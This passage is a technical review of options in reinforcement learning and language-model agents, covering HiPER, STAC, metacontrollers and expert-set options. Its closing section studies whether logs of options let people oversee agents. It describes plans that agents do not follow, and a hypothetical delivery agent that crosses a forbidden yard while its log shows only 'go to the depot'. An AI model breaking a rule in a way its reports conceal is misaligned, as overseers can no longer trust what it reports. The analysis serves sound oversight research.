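- The switch rate is the share of consecutive steps between which the active option changes, which is how *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* defines it for groups of components inside a language model.
- The mean duration is the number of steps from the start of an option until it stops.
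- The share of time per option is the proportion of all steps that the agent spends in each one.

| Behaviour | Termination rate | Switch rate | Mean duration | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, with changing options | near 1 | high | about 1 step | spread out |
| Collapse, with the same option picked again | near 1 | near 0 | about 1 step | one option dominates |
| One option that never stops | near 0 | near 0 | whole episode | one option dominates |
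| Lasting options that take turns | low | low | many steps | spread out |
| Stale persistence | low | low | many steps | often spread out |

A low switch rate alone could indicate any of the cases in the last four rows. The termination rate distinguishes an option that never terminates from one that the agent keeps picking again. This matters to anyone who wants to intervene between options, because the agent passes through a decision point each time it picks the same option again, but not while an option continues.

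Duration can mislead in the other direction. In the four-room results, OC²'s options lasted twice as long as those of ordinary option-critic (3.0 steps against 1.5), but more than half of option-critic's terminations led back to the same option. Dividing the average episode length by the number of unbroken stretches with one option (the number of switches plus one) gives about 3.2 steps for both methods. By that measure, OC² was no more persistent, though it stopped its options less often and reached the goal sooner.

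Options that get equal shares of time may still be copies of each other, like the two that both learned to run the cheetah backward. An experimenter can check by comparing the actions they choose in the same states. To test whether letting options last more than one step affects performance, the experimenter can train an otherwise identical agent with β = 1 everywhere, as Liu and Jing did.

None of the four measures separates stale persistence from useful commitment, because the agent behaves the same way in both cases and only the task has changed. A fifth measure, how often the agent continues an option while another has a higher estimated value, fails just after a change, when the estimates still describe the old task. A more reliable test is to change the task on purpose and count successes in the first few episodes afterwards. An average over many episodes can hide a delay in adapting.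 In Pinball, the fixed-charge agents succeeded in 88% of the 250 episodes after the goal moved, although most of them failed in all of the first ten.

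## Options in language models and language-model agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language-model agent uses such a model to act. At each turn, it reads a description of its situation and writes a command, and the environment responds. Neither process requires the model to stay with one course of action for more than a step, so researchers have added something that persists across steps, such as a subgoal written in words, a pattern that a second network imposes on the model's internal activations, or a set of components that the model may use.

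| What persists | Primitive action | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Written subgoal | One command | The model writes SWITCH |
| Pattern imposed on activations | One movement | A gate in the second network lets a new pattern in |
| Set of active components | One token | A small controller in each layer picks a new set |

All of these designs leave out the initiation set, so any option can start at any point.

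### KEEP or SWITCH

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in successful runs by agents without an explicit hierarchy, the commands fell into stretches that each served one subgoal. To put a clean cup in a cabinet, for example, an agent looks for a cup, washes it and puts it away. But such an agent keeps no record of which stretch it is in, and it sometimes goes to the cabinet before it has picked up the cup.

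With the HiPER method, the model writes three things at every turn, in this order:

1. It writes KEEP or SWITCH.
2. It writes the current subgoal. After KEEP it copies the old subgoal, and after SWITCH it composes a new one.
3. It writes a command for the environment.

The termination probability β is the probability that the model writes SWITCH, given the situation and the old subgoal. Composing a new subgoal corresponds to the policy over options, and choosing the command corresponds to the intra-option policy. A single language model writes all these parts in order, so its command can depend on the subgoal it has just written.

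A HiPER agent can write any subgoal instead of choosing from a list, so its options are harder to count than those of an option-critic agent, which has a fixed number. "Find a cup" and "look for a mug", for example, may lead to the same commands, in which case an agent that switches from one to the other changes its subgoal but not its behaviour.

### Training the decision to switch

HiPER trains the model with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates the value of composing a new subgoal in the current situation (the reselection value V) and the value of continuing with a given subgoal (the option value Q). The method assigns credit to commands within each stretch, and also credits the last command in a stretch with the value of the situation it leads to. The critic treats each subgoal as one long action, as in an SMDP, and discounts the value of what follows according to the length of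 the stretch.

The credit for the switching decision depends on V − Q, the option advantage with its sign reversed:

- after SWITCH, the credit is (1 − β)(V − Q)
- after KEEP, the credit is −β(V − Q)

At the half-open door, β was 0.4, Q was 0.60 and V was 0.75. An agent that switches there receives a credit of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, which makes SWITCH more likely next time. An agent that keeps its subgoal receives −0.4 × 0.15 = −0.06, which makes KEEP less likely. If β is the sigmoid of one parameter φ, the average change in φ over both outcomes is 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.036 at a learning rate of 1. Option-critic changed φ by the same amount at this door, so HiPER's rule is a sampled version of the termination gradient.

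One cause of option collapse should be weaker in HiPER because its policy over options is not greedy. V is an average over all the subgoals the model might compose, so the value Q of a good subgoal can exceed V, and that subgoal can last longer. However, when a new subgoal would lead to the same commands as the old one, V − Q is close to zero, and training does little to discourage a pointless switch.

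### How much the written subgoals helped

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER in two text environments that reward only the final outcome. ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it on a table. WebShop simulates an online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. The best earlier method, a flat one called GiGPO, reached 90.8% and 75.2%.

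HiPER changes both what the model writes and how training assigns credit. To separate the effects of these changes, Peng and colleagues also trained flat methods with the KEEP-or-SWITCH format. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods for language models.

| Training method | Ordinary format | KEEP-or-SWITCH format |
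|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, so the PPO row is the closest comparison. The format added 13 points to PPO, and the new way of assigning credit added 14 more. GRPO gained nothing from the format, and the untrained model did worse with it. HiPER leads GiGPO with the same format by four points, which could be chance with three runs each.

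During training on ALFWorld, the agent switched subgoals increasingly often at first, then settled into keeping each one for several turns. Peng and colleagues conclude that HiPER avoids both switching at every turn and never switching.

### Charging for early switches and for late ones

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from running HiPER's public code on a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training on ALFWorld, the agent dropped most subgoals after a single turn and kept a few for a long time. It replaced a subgoal that had lasted one turn on 55% of all turns, and on another 15% it kept a subgoal that was already at least eight turns old.

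The two papers used different models, which may explain the disagreement. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues also set two of HiPER's penalties, both connected with KEEP, to zero.

Their remedy is called STAC. It counts how many turns the current subgoal has been active and makes two charges:

- 0.1 for writing SWITCH when the subgoal has lasted only one turn
- 0.1 for writing KEEP when the subgoal has lasted eight turns or more

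STAC penalizes both stopping a subgoal too early and continuing it too long, whereas a deliberation cost penalizes only stopping. STAC applies no penalty while the subgoal is between two and seven turns old.

STAC subtracts its penalties only from the credit for the KEEP-or-SWITCH decision, leaving the task reward, the critic's targets and the credit for subgoals and commands unchanged. Before this step, HiPER rescales the switching credit by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. A penalty of 0.1 is therefore a tenth of a standard deviation whatever the size of the rewards, which removes one of the difficulties of setting η. For example, if a decision to switch has a rescaled credit of +0.05 and the subgoal is three turns old, the credit stays at +0.05 and switching becomes more likely. If the subgoal is one turn old, the 0.1 penalty lowers the credit to −0.05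 and switching becomes less likely.

The lower threshold exists because a subgoal that always ends after one turn adds nothing to a flat policy. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues set the upper threshold by dividing the limit of 50 turns per ALFWorld episode by 5.6, the average number of subgoals in solved tasks. This gives about nine turns per subgoal, and they chose eight without tuning it. The right number varies a lot between tasks. The same calculation gives 14 turns per subgoal for examining an object under a lamp and six for fetching two objects and putting them away. The penalty depends only on a subgoal's age, so a ten-turn search for the lamp would count as stale even if it were going well.

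### What STAC changed

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. They trained each model three times in each of the two environments, using a different random seed and 150 updates for each run.

With Qwen3, the rate of premature replanning (the share of turns on which the agent replaced a one-turn subgoal) fell from 0.553 to 0.073 on ALFWorld and from 0.597 to 0.151 on WebShop. The rate of keeping old subgoals also fell, from 0.147 to 0.098 on ALFWorld and from 0.110 to 0.039 on WebShop. The average length of a subgoal on ALFWorld rose from 1.7 to 4.0 turns.

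The next table gives success rates at each run's best checkpoint, the saved version of the model that did best in validation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good.

| Model and environment | HiPER | STAC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% | 0.046 |
| Qwen3, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% | 0.038 |
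| Llama, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% | 0.008 |
| Llama, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% | 0.019 |

STAC was also ahead in all four cases at the end of training, with p-values between 0.004 and 0.055, so seven of the eight comparisons pass the usual threshold of 0.05. But with three runs per method, the size of the gains is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from almost zero to 16 points. A strict correction for eight comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.006, and only Llama on ALFWorld at the end of training would pass. The charge of 0.1 came from trying several values on ALFWorld with Qwen3, which slightly inflates the result in that row.

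The evidence is much stronger for the change in how long subgoals last than for the change in success. The table below shows the effect of each charge on its own, again with Qwen3 on ALFWorld.

| Charges | Premature replanning | Keeping after eight turns | Mean length in turns | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HiPER) | 0.553 | 0.147 | 1.7 | 83.3% |
| Early switches only | 0.085 | 0.185 | 4.7 | 89.2% |
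| Late keeping only | 0.565 | 0.045 | 1.6 | 84.1% |
| Both (STAC) | 0.073 | 0.098 | 4.0 | 91.4% |

Each penalty reduced only the error it targeted. The penalty for switching options too early accounts for most of the rise in success, though even its six-point gain could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The penalty for keeping an option too long made little difference to success in these runs.

Larger charges reduced both errors further but did not improve the agent's success rate. At a charge of 0.4, premature replanning fell to 0.022, but success dropped to 87.5%. Some subgoals should probably end after one turn, for instance when the agent opens a drawer and finds the missing object.

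The biggest improvement was in tasks that involve two objects, where the agent has to finish with one before turning to the other. Average success rose from 23% to 81%, though HiPER's runs varied enormously. One of its three runs ended with only 1.6% of its outputs in the correct format, so a program could almost never read its KEEP or SWITCH decisions. That run still succeeded in 81% of validation episodes, so a high success rate is not evidence that the agent is using its subgoals.

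Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues did not test simpler remedies, such as forbidding SWITCH on the turn after a new subgoal. They repeated the ALFWorld comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Peng and colleagues had used, where the gain was smaller, between four and five points.

### Replanning in larger agents

These are small models by the standards of 2026. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of replanning in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. They told it to write a new plan every k steps and varied k. They tested it in Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, and in a search through a network of nodes where the agent could see only its surroundings.

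In both environments, the agent did best when it planned at an intermediate frequency. Planning at every step used the most computation but gave worse results. In the network search, the agent that always planned also retraced its path most often, which would be expected if each new plan partly undid the last. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, showed the same general pattern, as did tests in a third environment.

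Prompting alone didn't make models plan at sensible times. When Paglieri and colleagues asked models to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or never. Learned options tend towards the same two extremes.

They therefore trained a smaller model of 8 billion parameters in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games in which the 70-billion-parameter model had planned every 2 to 12 steps. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each token in a plan. This works like a deliberation cost, except that the penalty increases with the length of the plan. If the agent writes no new plan, the old one stays in force, without the agent having to write KEEP.

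The trained agent scored slightly higher in Crafter than the 70-billion-parameter model did without training (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85% fewer tokens. The imitation stage was essential, since with reinforcement learning alone, an agent that could plan performed worse than one that never planned.

Paglieri and colleagues used another language model to judge the outcome of each plan. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed from 16% to 20%, and the share it dropped for a good reason from 35% to 41%. If both are shares of all plans, the agent still neither completed nor sensibly abandoned about two plans in five after training. Higher penalties made the agent plan less without lowering its score much. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agent had by then absorbed some of the planning into its weights. The agent could also follow plans written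 by a person, which helped it collect diamonds, the last goal of the game. No agent had done this on its own.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues describe HIPIF, a method in which the agent checks at every step whether the active subgoal is complete. If it is, the agent condenses the history of that subgoal into a short summary and writes the next subgoal. Stopping is therefore supposed to mean that the subgoal succeeded, which the termination probability β alone does not imply, but the agent still judges success itself. In another method, HiMAC, the agent writes the whole list of subgoals before carrying them out.

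Some agents described as using options do not have temporally extended ones. *Towards General Computer Control with Hierarchical Agents and Multi-Level Action Spaces* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents a small agent that operates a desktop computer as a two-level option process. A manager picks a type of action, such as a single key or a mouse action, and a second policy picks the exact key or position. But the agent makes both choices at every time step, so each option lasts one step. The agent can learn to stop early, but this ends the whole task instead of returning control to the manager.

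### Steering a model through its activations

A written subgoal influences a model through the text it reads. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) instead change the model's activations.

The base models predict an agent's next movement in the way that a language model predicts the next token, but they are not language models. The training data came from expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours, and it contained no labels for the subgoals. The two environments were a grid world and a physics simulation in which the agent controls the joints of a four-legged robot known as the ant.

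The base models still learned to represent the subgoals. In the grid world, a simple classifier could read the current subgoal from the model's activations, and it became more accurate as the agent moved and its destination became clearer. Kobayashi and colleagues learned one matrix U for each subgoal and used it to change the activations e to e + Ue halfway through the network. Applying a subgoal's matrix made the agent head for that location. By applying the matrices in the right order, they could make the agent complete longer sequences of subgoals than the model had seen in training.

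This still required a person to say which subgoal was active at each moment. To remove that need, Kobayashi and colleagues added a second network, the metacontroller, and froze the base model so that it could no longer change. At each time step t, the metacontroller works as follows:

1. An encoder proposes a code, which is a short list of numbers. During this stage of training it can see the whole run, including the future.
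2. A gate, β_t, mixes the proposed code with the previous one: new code = β_t × proposal + (1 − β_t) × previous code.
3. A decoder turns the new code into a matrix U, which changes the base model's activations.
4. The base model predicts the next movement, and the metacontroller adjusts itself to improve the prediction.

The gate β_t acts as the termination function, but it is a proportion, not a probability. If one entry of the old code is 1.0, the proposed value is 0.2 and β_t is 0.4, the new entry is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.68. The new code is thus a blend of the old code and the proposal, whereas an option with β = 0.4 stops with probability 0.4 and otherwise continues.

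After training, the gate was nearly always close to 0 or 1. It opened when the expert moved to a new subgoal and stayed shut in between, so the switches matched the changes of subgoal almost perfectly. Training used no labels marking where these changes occurred and no penalty for switching.

The training objective instead penalizes the information in the proposed codes. A proposal of pure noise incurs no penalty, and it does no harm as long as the gate ignores it. The model can therefore predict the movements with the smallest penalty by sending one informative code when the subgoal changes and then keeping it.

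Freezing the base model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it jointly with the metacontroller, the gate usually opened only at the start, much as in learned hierarchies where one option runs for the whole episode. A likely reason is that the encoder has access to future steps and can put the whole route into its first code, which a base model that is still training can learn to decode. A frozen model responds only to patterns it already associates with a single subgoal.

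### Reinforcement learning on the codes

Kobayashi and colleagues then used the codes to train an agent on new tasks, in which it received a reward only after visiting a longer series of locations in the right order. An agent that sampled its movements from the base model succeeded about once in a million attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning had almost no rewards to learn from.

In a method called internal reinforcement learning, a new policy replaces the encoder. This policy has no access to future information. It reads the base model's activations and chooses a code, which stays in force until the gate next opens. The gate now uses a threshold, so it is either open or shut. Everything except the new policy is frozen. The base model is part of the policy's environment, and the policy needs to make only a few decisions to complete a task that takes many movements.

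The new policy reached a high success rate in both environments. All the alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes:

- ordinary reinforcement learning on single movements
- an earlier method for finding options in unlabelled behaviour, called CompILE
- a metacontroller trained jointly with its base model
- a metacontroller with β_t forced to 1, so that it switched at every step

The last of these is the most informative because it is the same system without lasting options. Kobayashi and colleagues imposed the forced switching while the metacontroller was first learning, so the system could adapt to it. Its success rate started fairly high, so its codes were already useful for exploring, but it didn't improve. Learning required identifying which of a great many decisions had led to the single reward at the end. In NetHack, by contrast, Matthews and colleagues found that options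 helped mainly with exploration. Rewards were far more frequent in NetHack, which may be why credit assignment mattered less.

Both environments consist of subgoals by design, which gave the metacontroller a clean structure to find. Kobayashi and colleagues name reasoning in language models as a direction for future work. Some evidence suggests that language models have internal signals related to switching. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) examines models as they list items, typically several from one category before they move to another. It reports that activations just before a change of category differ from those before another item of the same category. The signal also grows as the model lists more items from one category, as if the chance of stopping rose with time. However, moving between categories in a list is very different from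 carrying out a task with several stages, and no one has shown that a metacontroller could use such signals.

### Keeping the same experts active

Many large language models contain groups of smaller networks called experts. In such a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer picks a few experts for every token. The model gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 24 layers with 32 experts each and uses four experts per layer for each token. This saves computation but not memory, because the router may pick any of the 32 for the next token.

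*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* uses options to reduce how often a graphics processor must load new experts. If the processor held only the four experts in use, it would have to load new ones for about 95% of tokens. Holding 16 experts per layer would reduce this to between 54% and 59%. The paper treats the choice of those 16 as an option. The set stays in place over many tokens, and the router picks its four experts from within it. A small controller in each layer computes a termination probability from the layer's activations and the current set. If the option terminates, the controller draws a new set.

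The controllers learn by option-critic with a deliberation cost, which here corresponds to the time it takes to load each new set. The reward for each token is its log probability under the original model minus its log probability under the modified model. The average reward is highest, at zero, when the two models make identical predictions. Adapters, small trainable additions to the network, let the model itself adjust while the controllers learn.

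The table gives accuracy with 16 experts per layer on mathematics problems (MATH) and on general knowledge questions in English (MMLU) and other languages (MMMLU). The third column is for a model that permanently keeps the 16 experts it uses most.

| Test | Original model | Fixed set | Learned sets, η = 0.02 | Learned sets, η = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.5% | 53.5% | 64.0% | 55.0% |
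| MMLU | 79.5% | 55.5% | 72.5% | 63.0% |
| MMMLU | 67.5% | 42.0% | 59.5% | 49.5% |
| Switch rate | 54–59% | 0% | about 4% | 1.2% |

With the smaller deliberation cost, the switch rate fell from over 50% to below 5%, and the model kept about 90% of its original accuracy while using 37% less GPU memory. A larger deliberation cost made switches rarer and answers worse. On MATH, the model was then hardly better than one with a fixed set of experts. With only eight experts per layer, the model kept about 38% of its original accuracy on MATH and about 60% on the other tests.

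Each setting had a single training run, and each test had 200 questions, so most of these accuracies are uncertain by six or seven points either way. Part of the advantage over the fixed set may come from the adapters, since training adjusted the model as well as the choice of experts.

### Why a set of experts need not be a behaviour

The option open-the-door produces different movements from return-to-charger, and a HiPER agent should write different commands when its subgoal changes. Training does not reward different sets of experts for producing different text. The reward is highest when the modified model writes exactly what the original would have written, whichever set is active, so if training succeeded completely, changing the set would have no effect on the text.

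The model has 24 active options at once, one per layer, and each can stop at a different token. At a switch rate of 4.1%, a layer's set lasts about 24 tokens on average. But if the layers switched independently, at least one of them would change its set at 1 − 0.959²⁴, or about 63%, of all tokens. Long stretches without a change would be rare, and the layers would share no boundary between one activity and the next.

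A layer can choose among about 600 million sets of 16 experts, and within each set the router picks a new group of four for every token. Some sets may be associated with mathematics or German. An experimenter could test this by forcing the same set on many prompts and checking whether the answers change consistently. The tests of accuracy and switch rate measure how well the model saves memory while preserving its answers, not whether sets have such associations.

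## Whether options make an agent easier to understand

A list of every small movement a robot makes in an hour is too long to read, but options can make it much shorter. Klissarov and colleagues argue that hierarchical reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes options, could provide "an interpretable interface for AI alignment", the task of making AI systems act as people intend. Their example is a robot finding its way through a building. An observer can learn little from the forces at its joints, but can follow "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and can correct the robot at that level.

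Klissarov and colleagues also say that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour people can interpret and that abstraction can hide important details. In the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Luo makes the same claim, qualified with "(sometimes)", and warns against too much abstraction.

### Four premises

Take a delivery agent whose log reads "go to the depot". A person who reads this entry understands what the agent is doing only if four things are true:

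1. The log shows the option that is really active.
2. "Go to the depot" has the same meaning each time it appears.
3. The option governs the agent's actions while it is active.
4. The option starts and stops at the decisions that matter, so nothing important happens between two entries.

Much of the evidence is pictures of trajectories that show where each option was active in a few runs. It is stronger evidence if the options match subgoals the experimenter already knows, but a match does not show that the options cause the behaviour. To test that, an experimenter has to swap one option for another and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. This test does not involve anyone trying to understand the agent, so a claim that options make it easier to understand also needs studies in which people predict or correct what it does.

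### Seeing which option is active

The program that runs an option-critic agent has to store the number of the active option, so logging it is easy. But a person reading "3, 3, 3, 1" in the log still has to work out what option 3 does by watching the agent use it. The metacontroller's options are even harder to interpret, because each one is a list of continuous numbers rather than an entry in a fixed set.

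The classifier that Kobayashi and colleagues used to predict subgoals from activations does not solve this, because training it required the true subgoal at every step, which nobody has for options that an agent invented itself. The classifier could identify the subgoal anywhere from the middle of the network to the last layer, but changing the activations steered the agent best in the middle. An observer might therefore identify a subgoal correctly from activations that have little further influence on the agent's movements.

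### Whether an option keeps its meaning

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* includes pictures that colour each state on a path according to the active option. A healthy run has three colours. If one option is active throughout, the path has a single colour, and a log of the run would repeat the same entry. If an agent uses four options equally often, each log entry carries 2 bits of information. If one option makes up 97% of the entries and the other three make up 1% each, an entry carries only 0.24 bits on average. Options that collapse to single steps cause the opposite problem, because they make the log as long as the list of primitive actions.

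An option may also behave inconsistently from one state to the next. Liu and Jing found that a typical option had committed to a wrong action in about three-fifths of states. They trace this to the original option-critic, which multiplies each action's advantage by 250 before converting it to a probability. With four actions, an advantage of 0.008 raises an action's probability from 25% to 71%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to 99.9%. Early in training, differences of this size are mostly errors, so the option's choice in each state is close to arbitrary. An observer who watched an option in one room and named it for what it did there would have little basis for predicting what it would do in the next.

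More exploration during training fixes much of this problem. Even among agents that explored more, though, the share of states in which a typical option was wrong was 21 percentage points higher with eight options than with one, because the same amount of training had to cover eight policies.

Options can differ clearly from one another and still be hard to name. In an experiment in *Iterative Option Discovery for Planning, by Planning* (2023), an agent started in 1,000 random states of a maze that it controlled by choosing among buttons. Different options tended to reach different buttons, but the paper describes the learned options, apart from one that usually moved upwards, as "not very interpretable". Options can also be nearly identical, which *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* lists as a common failure. A log would then list almost the same behaviour under two names.

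*Attention Option-Critic* (2022) tries to make options more distinct by letting each one attend to different parts of the agent's observations. It reports that the resulting options are easier to interpret, but this is the researchers' qualitative judgement.

### Whether the option governs the actions

In an option-critic agent, the active option governs the actions because the program looks up that option's policy at every step. In other hierarchies, experiments are needed to check whether the higher level governs the actions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines a planner that sets subgoals for a lower-level controller in a task called PushT. When the experimenters replaced the planner's subgoals with true future states from recorded data, the controller succeeded in 73% of trials. The controller could follow good subgoals, so the main fault was in the planner's subgoals.

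A language-model agent that writes a subgoal and then a command has no built-in link between the two. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define such a link for driving models that write their reasoning before they plan a path. Under their definition, if an experimenter overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right whatever the camera images show. They prove that a model that meets this definition always writes text consistent with its actions. The converse is false, because a model can write consistent text but compute its path in some other way.

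Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the written reasoning of four driving models, kept the scene fixed and let each model plan again. These models have no options in the strict sense, since they write new text each time they plan, but a stated manoeuvre plays much the same role as a written subgoal. The researchers measured how far the planned path moved on average, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

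The table gives results for three models on the same set of driving scenes. The second column shows how often the path ended on the side, left or right, named in the model's unedited text. The other columns give the effect of each edit as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model | Path ends on stated side | Decision copied from another scene | Decision rewritten | Text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
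| AutoVLA | 89% | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 49% | 2% | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46% | 14% | 19% | under 1% |

AutoVLA has the best agreement between text and path, and on a second set of scenes its path matched the stated side 187 times out of 202. But it responded less to a changed decision than to the removal of the text. The images and driving instructions probably determine both the text and the path, so the two agree even though the text has little effect. Checking only for agreement would have wrongly suggested that the text controls the path.

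Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Its path responded to changes in the text, and rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by about two metres, but the path ended on the stated side no more often than chance. This measure may be too strict, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right could still end up on the right.

### Braking and grasping

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, found better results for speed with the same model, Alpamayo-1.5. They left the driving model unchanged and trained a second model to predict whether a piece of reasoning would turn out correct and to steer the wording when it looked wrong. In 300 difficult simulated drives, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, the total slowing after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, and the share of drives with a collision fell from 15.3%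 to 10.7%. Only the text had changed, so it must have affected the driving. Alpamayo-1.5 may act more reliably on what it writes about speed than on what it writes about direction.

The same method improved the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, but not its success at tasks. Correct statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, while success over 1,509 tasks stayed at about 78%. Before any correction, 81% of the model's texts included an intention to grasp or release. In the ten movements that followed, the gripper moved as stated after 9.0% of these statements, moved the opposite way after 14.9%, and moved less than 2 mm after the rest. An arm may need more than ten movements to reach an object, which explains some of the cases where the gripper barely moved. The opposite movements are harder to explain. After a statement about releasing,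 the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Karnik and colleagues then replaced all of the text in 100 tasks. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could be due to chance, though a true effect of up to about ten points could have gone unnoticed. The replacements changed 19% to 27% of the gripper's commands, but not towards what the new text described. The text therefore affected what the arm did, but a person reading it would have learned little about the arm's next movement.

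### Following a written plan

A plan is a list of subgoals that the agent writes in advance. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write a plan and then act without being forced to follow it. They counted a run as faithful if the agent carried out every checkable step in order, even if it took other actions in between. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for one model on software repair to 68% for another on web tasks.

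Agents were less likely to follow longer plans in full. For one model on ALFWorld's household tasks, the share of plans followed fell from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 1% for plans of eight to ten. Part of the drop comes from the strict rule, which counts a plan only if the agent follows every step. An agent with an 80% chance of following each step would complete 33% of five-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans.

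A program can enforce the order instead, by giving the agent one step at a time. When programs enforced the chosen type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The best type on ALFWorld involved carrying out several plans and keeping the most promising result, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Enforcement also guarantees only which step is active, so the agent could still issue commands that do not serve that step.

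*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) studied 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that periodically reminding agents of their plan reduced violations of it. Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which suggests that written plans influence what agents do even when the agents do not follow them closely.

### Options with names

A designer can avoid guessing what an option means by defining it with a statement that people already understand. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, Xu and Fekri (2021) use predicates, which are true-or-false statements written by a human expert, such as "the agent has the red key". Each option has one predicate as its subgoal, and its termination probability β equals 1 only in states where that predicate is true. Unless the episode ends first, the option therefore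 stops only when it has reached its subgoal, whereas options in general can stop without succeeding.

The agent then uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, to find out what must be true before it can achieve each subgoal and what changes afterwards. A person can read these rules and see, for instance, why the agent fetched a key before it went to a door. Xu and Fekri report that the agent needed about 30% to 40% less data than earlier methods.

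The method depends on the expert's list, so no option can target anything the list leaves out. The agent also receives the truth value of every predicate from the environment at each step. A real robot would have to recognise the red key from its camera, and each mistake would put a false entry in the log. The policy inside each option is still an ordinary learned policy that nobody can read.

In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to name options. They describe each state of an office task with four yes-or-no values: has coffee, has mail, delivered coffee and delivered mail. When an option changes the state from "has coffee" to "delivered coffee", the language model labels the option "act(coffee, office)". Yao and colleagues say that such labels make the agent inherently interpretable,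 but the results they report concern learning speed, compliance with rules and transfer to new tasks.

An option's label depends only on its start and end. If the agent carries the coffee through a row of potted plants, the option gets the same label as if the agent had walked around them, so the system needs a separate component to enforce a rule such as "do not pass through plants". The behaviour behind a label can also change, because when a new policy has the same label as a stored one, the agent uses whichever is more accurate. A person who has learned what "act(coffee, office)" looks like may later be wrong about it.

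| Kind of option | What fixes its meaning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone | Nothing outside the agent | No name, and no guarantee of a single purpose |
| Defined by a predicate | A subgoal written by an expert | Needs a reliable detector for every predicate, and excludes behaviour without one |
| Labelled by a language model | The change from start to end | Omits the route, and the policy behind the label may change |

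### Between two stops

Options sometimes end at the decisions an observer would pick, as they did at the intersections in Amidar. But when the termination function is learned from reward, options may not end at decisions that matter to a person but don't affect the reward.

Methods that look for important moments directly can miss them too. In *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues (2021) select the steps to mention by how hard each state is to avoid. In simulation, the agent takes a few random actions from a state and then heads for the goal again. A state counts as important if the agent often has to pass back through it, as with the only door between two rooms. Sakai and colleagues point out that this fails on a highway. A car that drives past its exit cannot easily return to it, so the exit gets a low score even though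 where the car ends up depends on which exit it takes.

Suppose the delivery agent can reach the depot in 12 steps by crossing a yard it must not enter, or in 16 steps by going around. The reward is +1 at the depot, γ = 0.9, and the designer forgot to include a penalty for the yard. The short route has value 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and the long route has value 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.19, so the agent learns an option that crosses the yard. The log for the trip has only one entry, "go to the depot", which does not show the route.

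That entry satisfies the first three premises. The logged option is the one running, it always heads for the depot, and if an experimenter swaps it for "go to the charger", the agent turns round. But the two routes separate after the fourth step, and the agent is in the yard from the fifth step to the eighth. β is 0 throughout, so the policy over options makes no choice there and the log gets no new entry. The planner's model of the option does not help either, because it contains only the expected reward and the discounted probability of each ending. A permitted route of the same length would have an identical model.

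An overseer who knows that the shortest permitted route takes 16 steps can tell that the agent broke the rule if the trip takes only 12. But if the agent slips in the yard and loses four steps, the trip takes 16 steps and looks normal.

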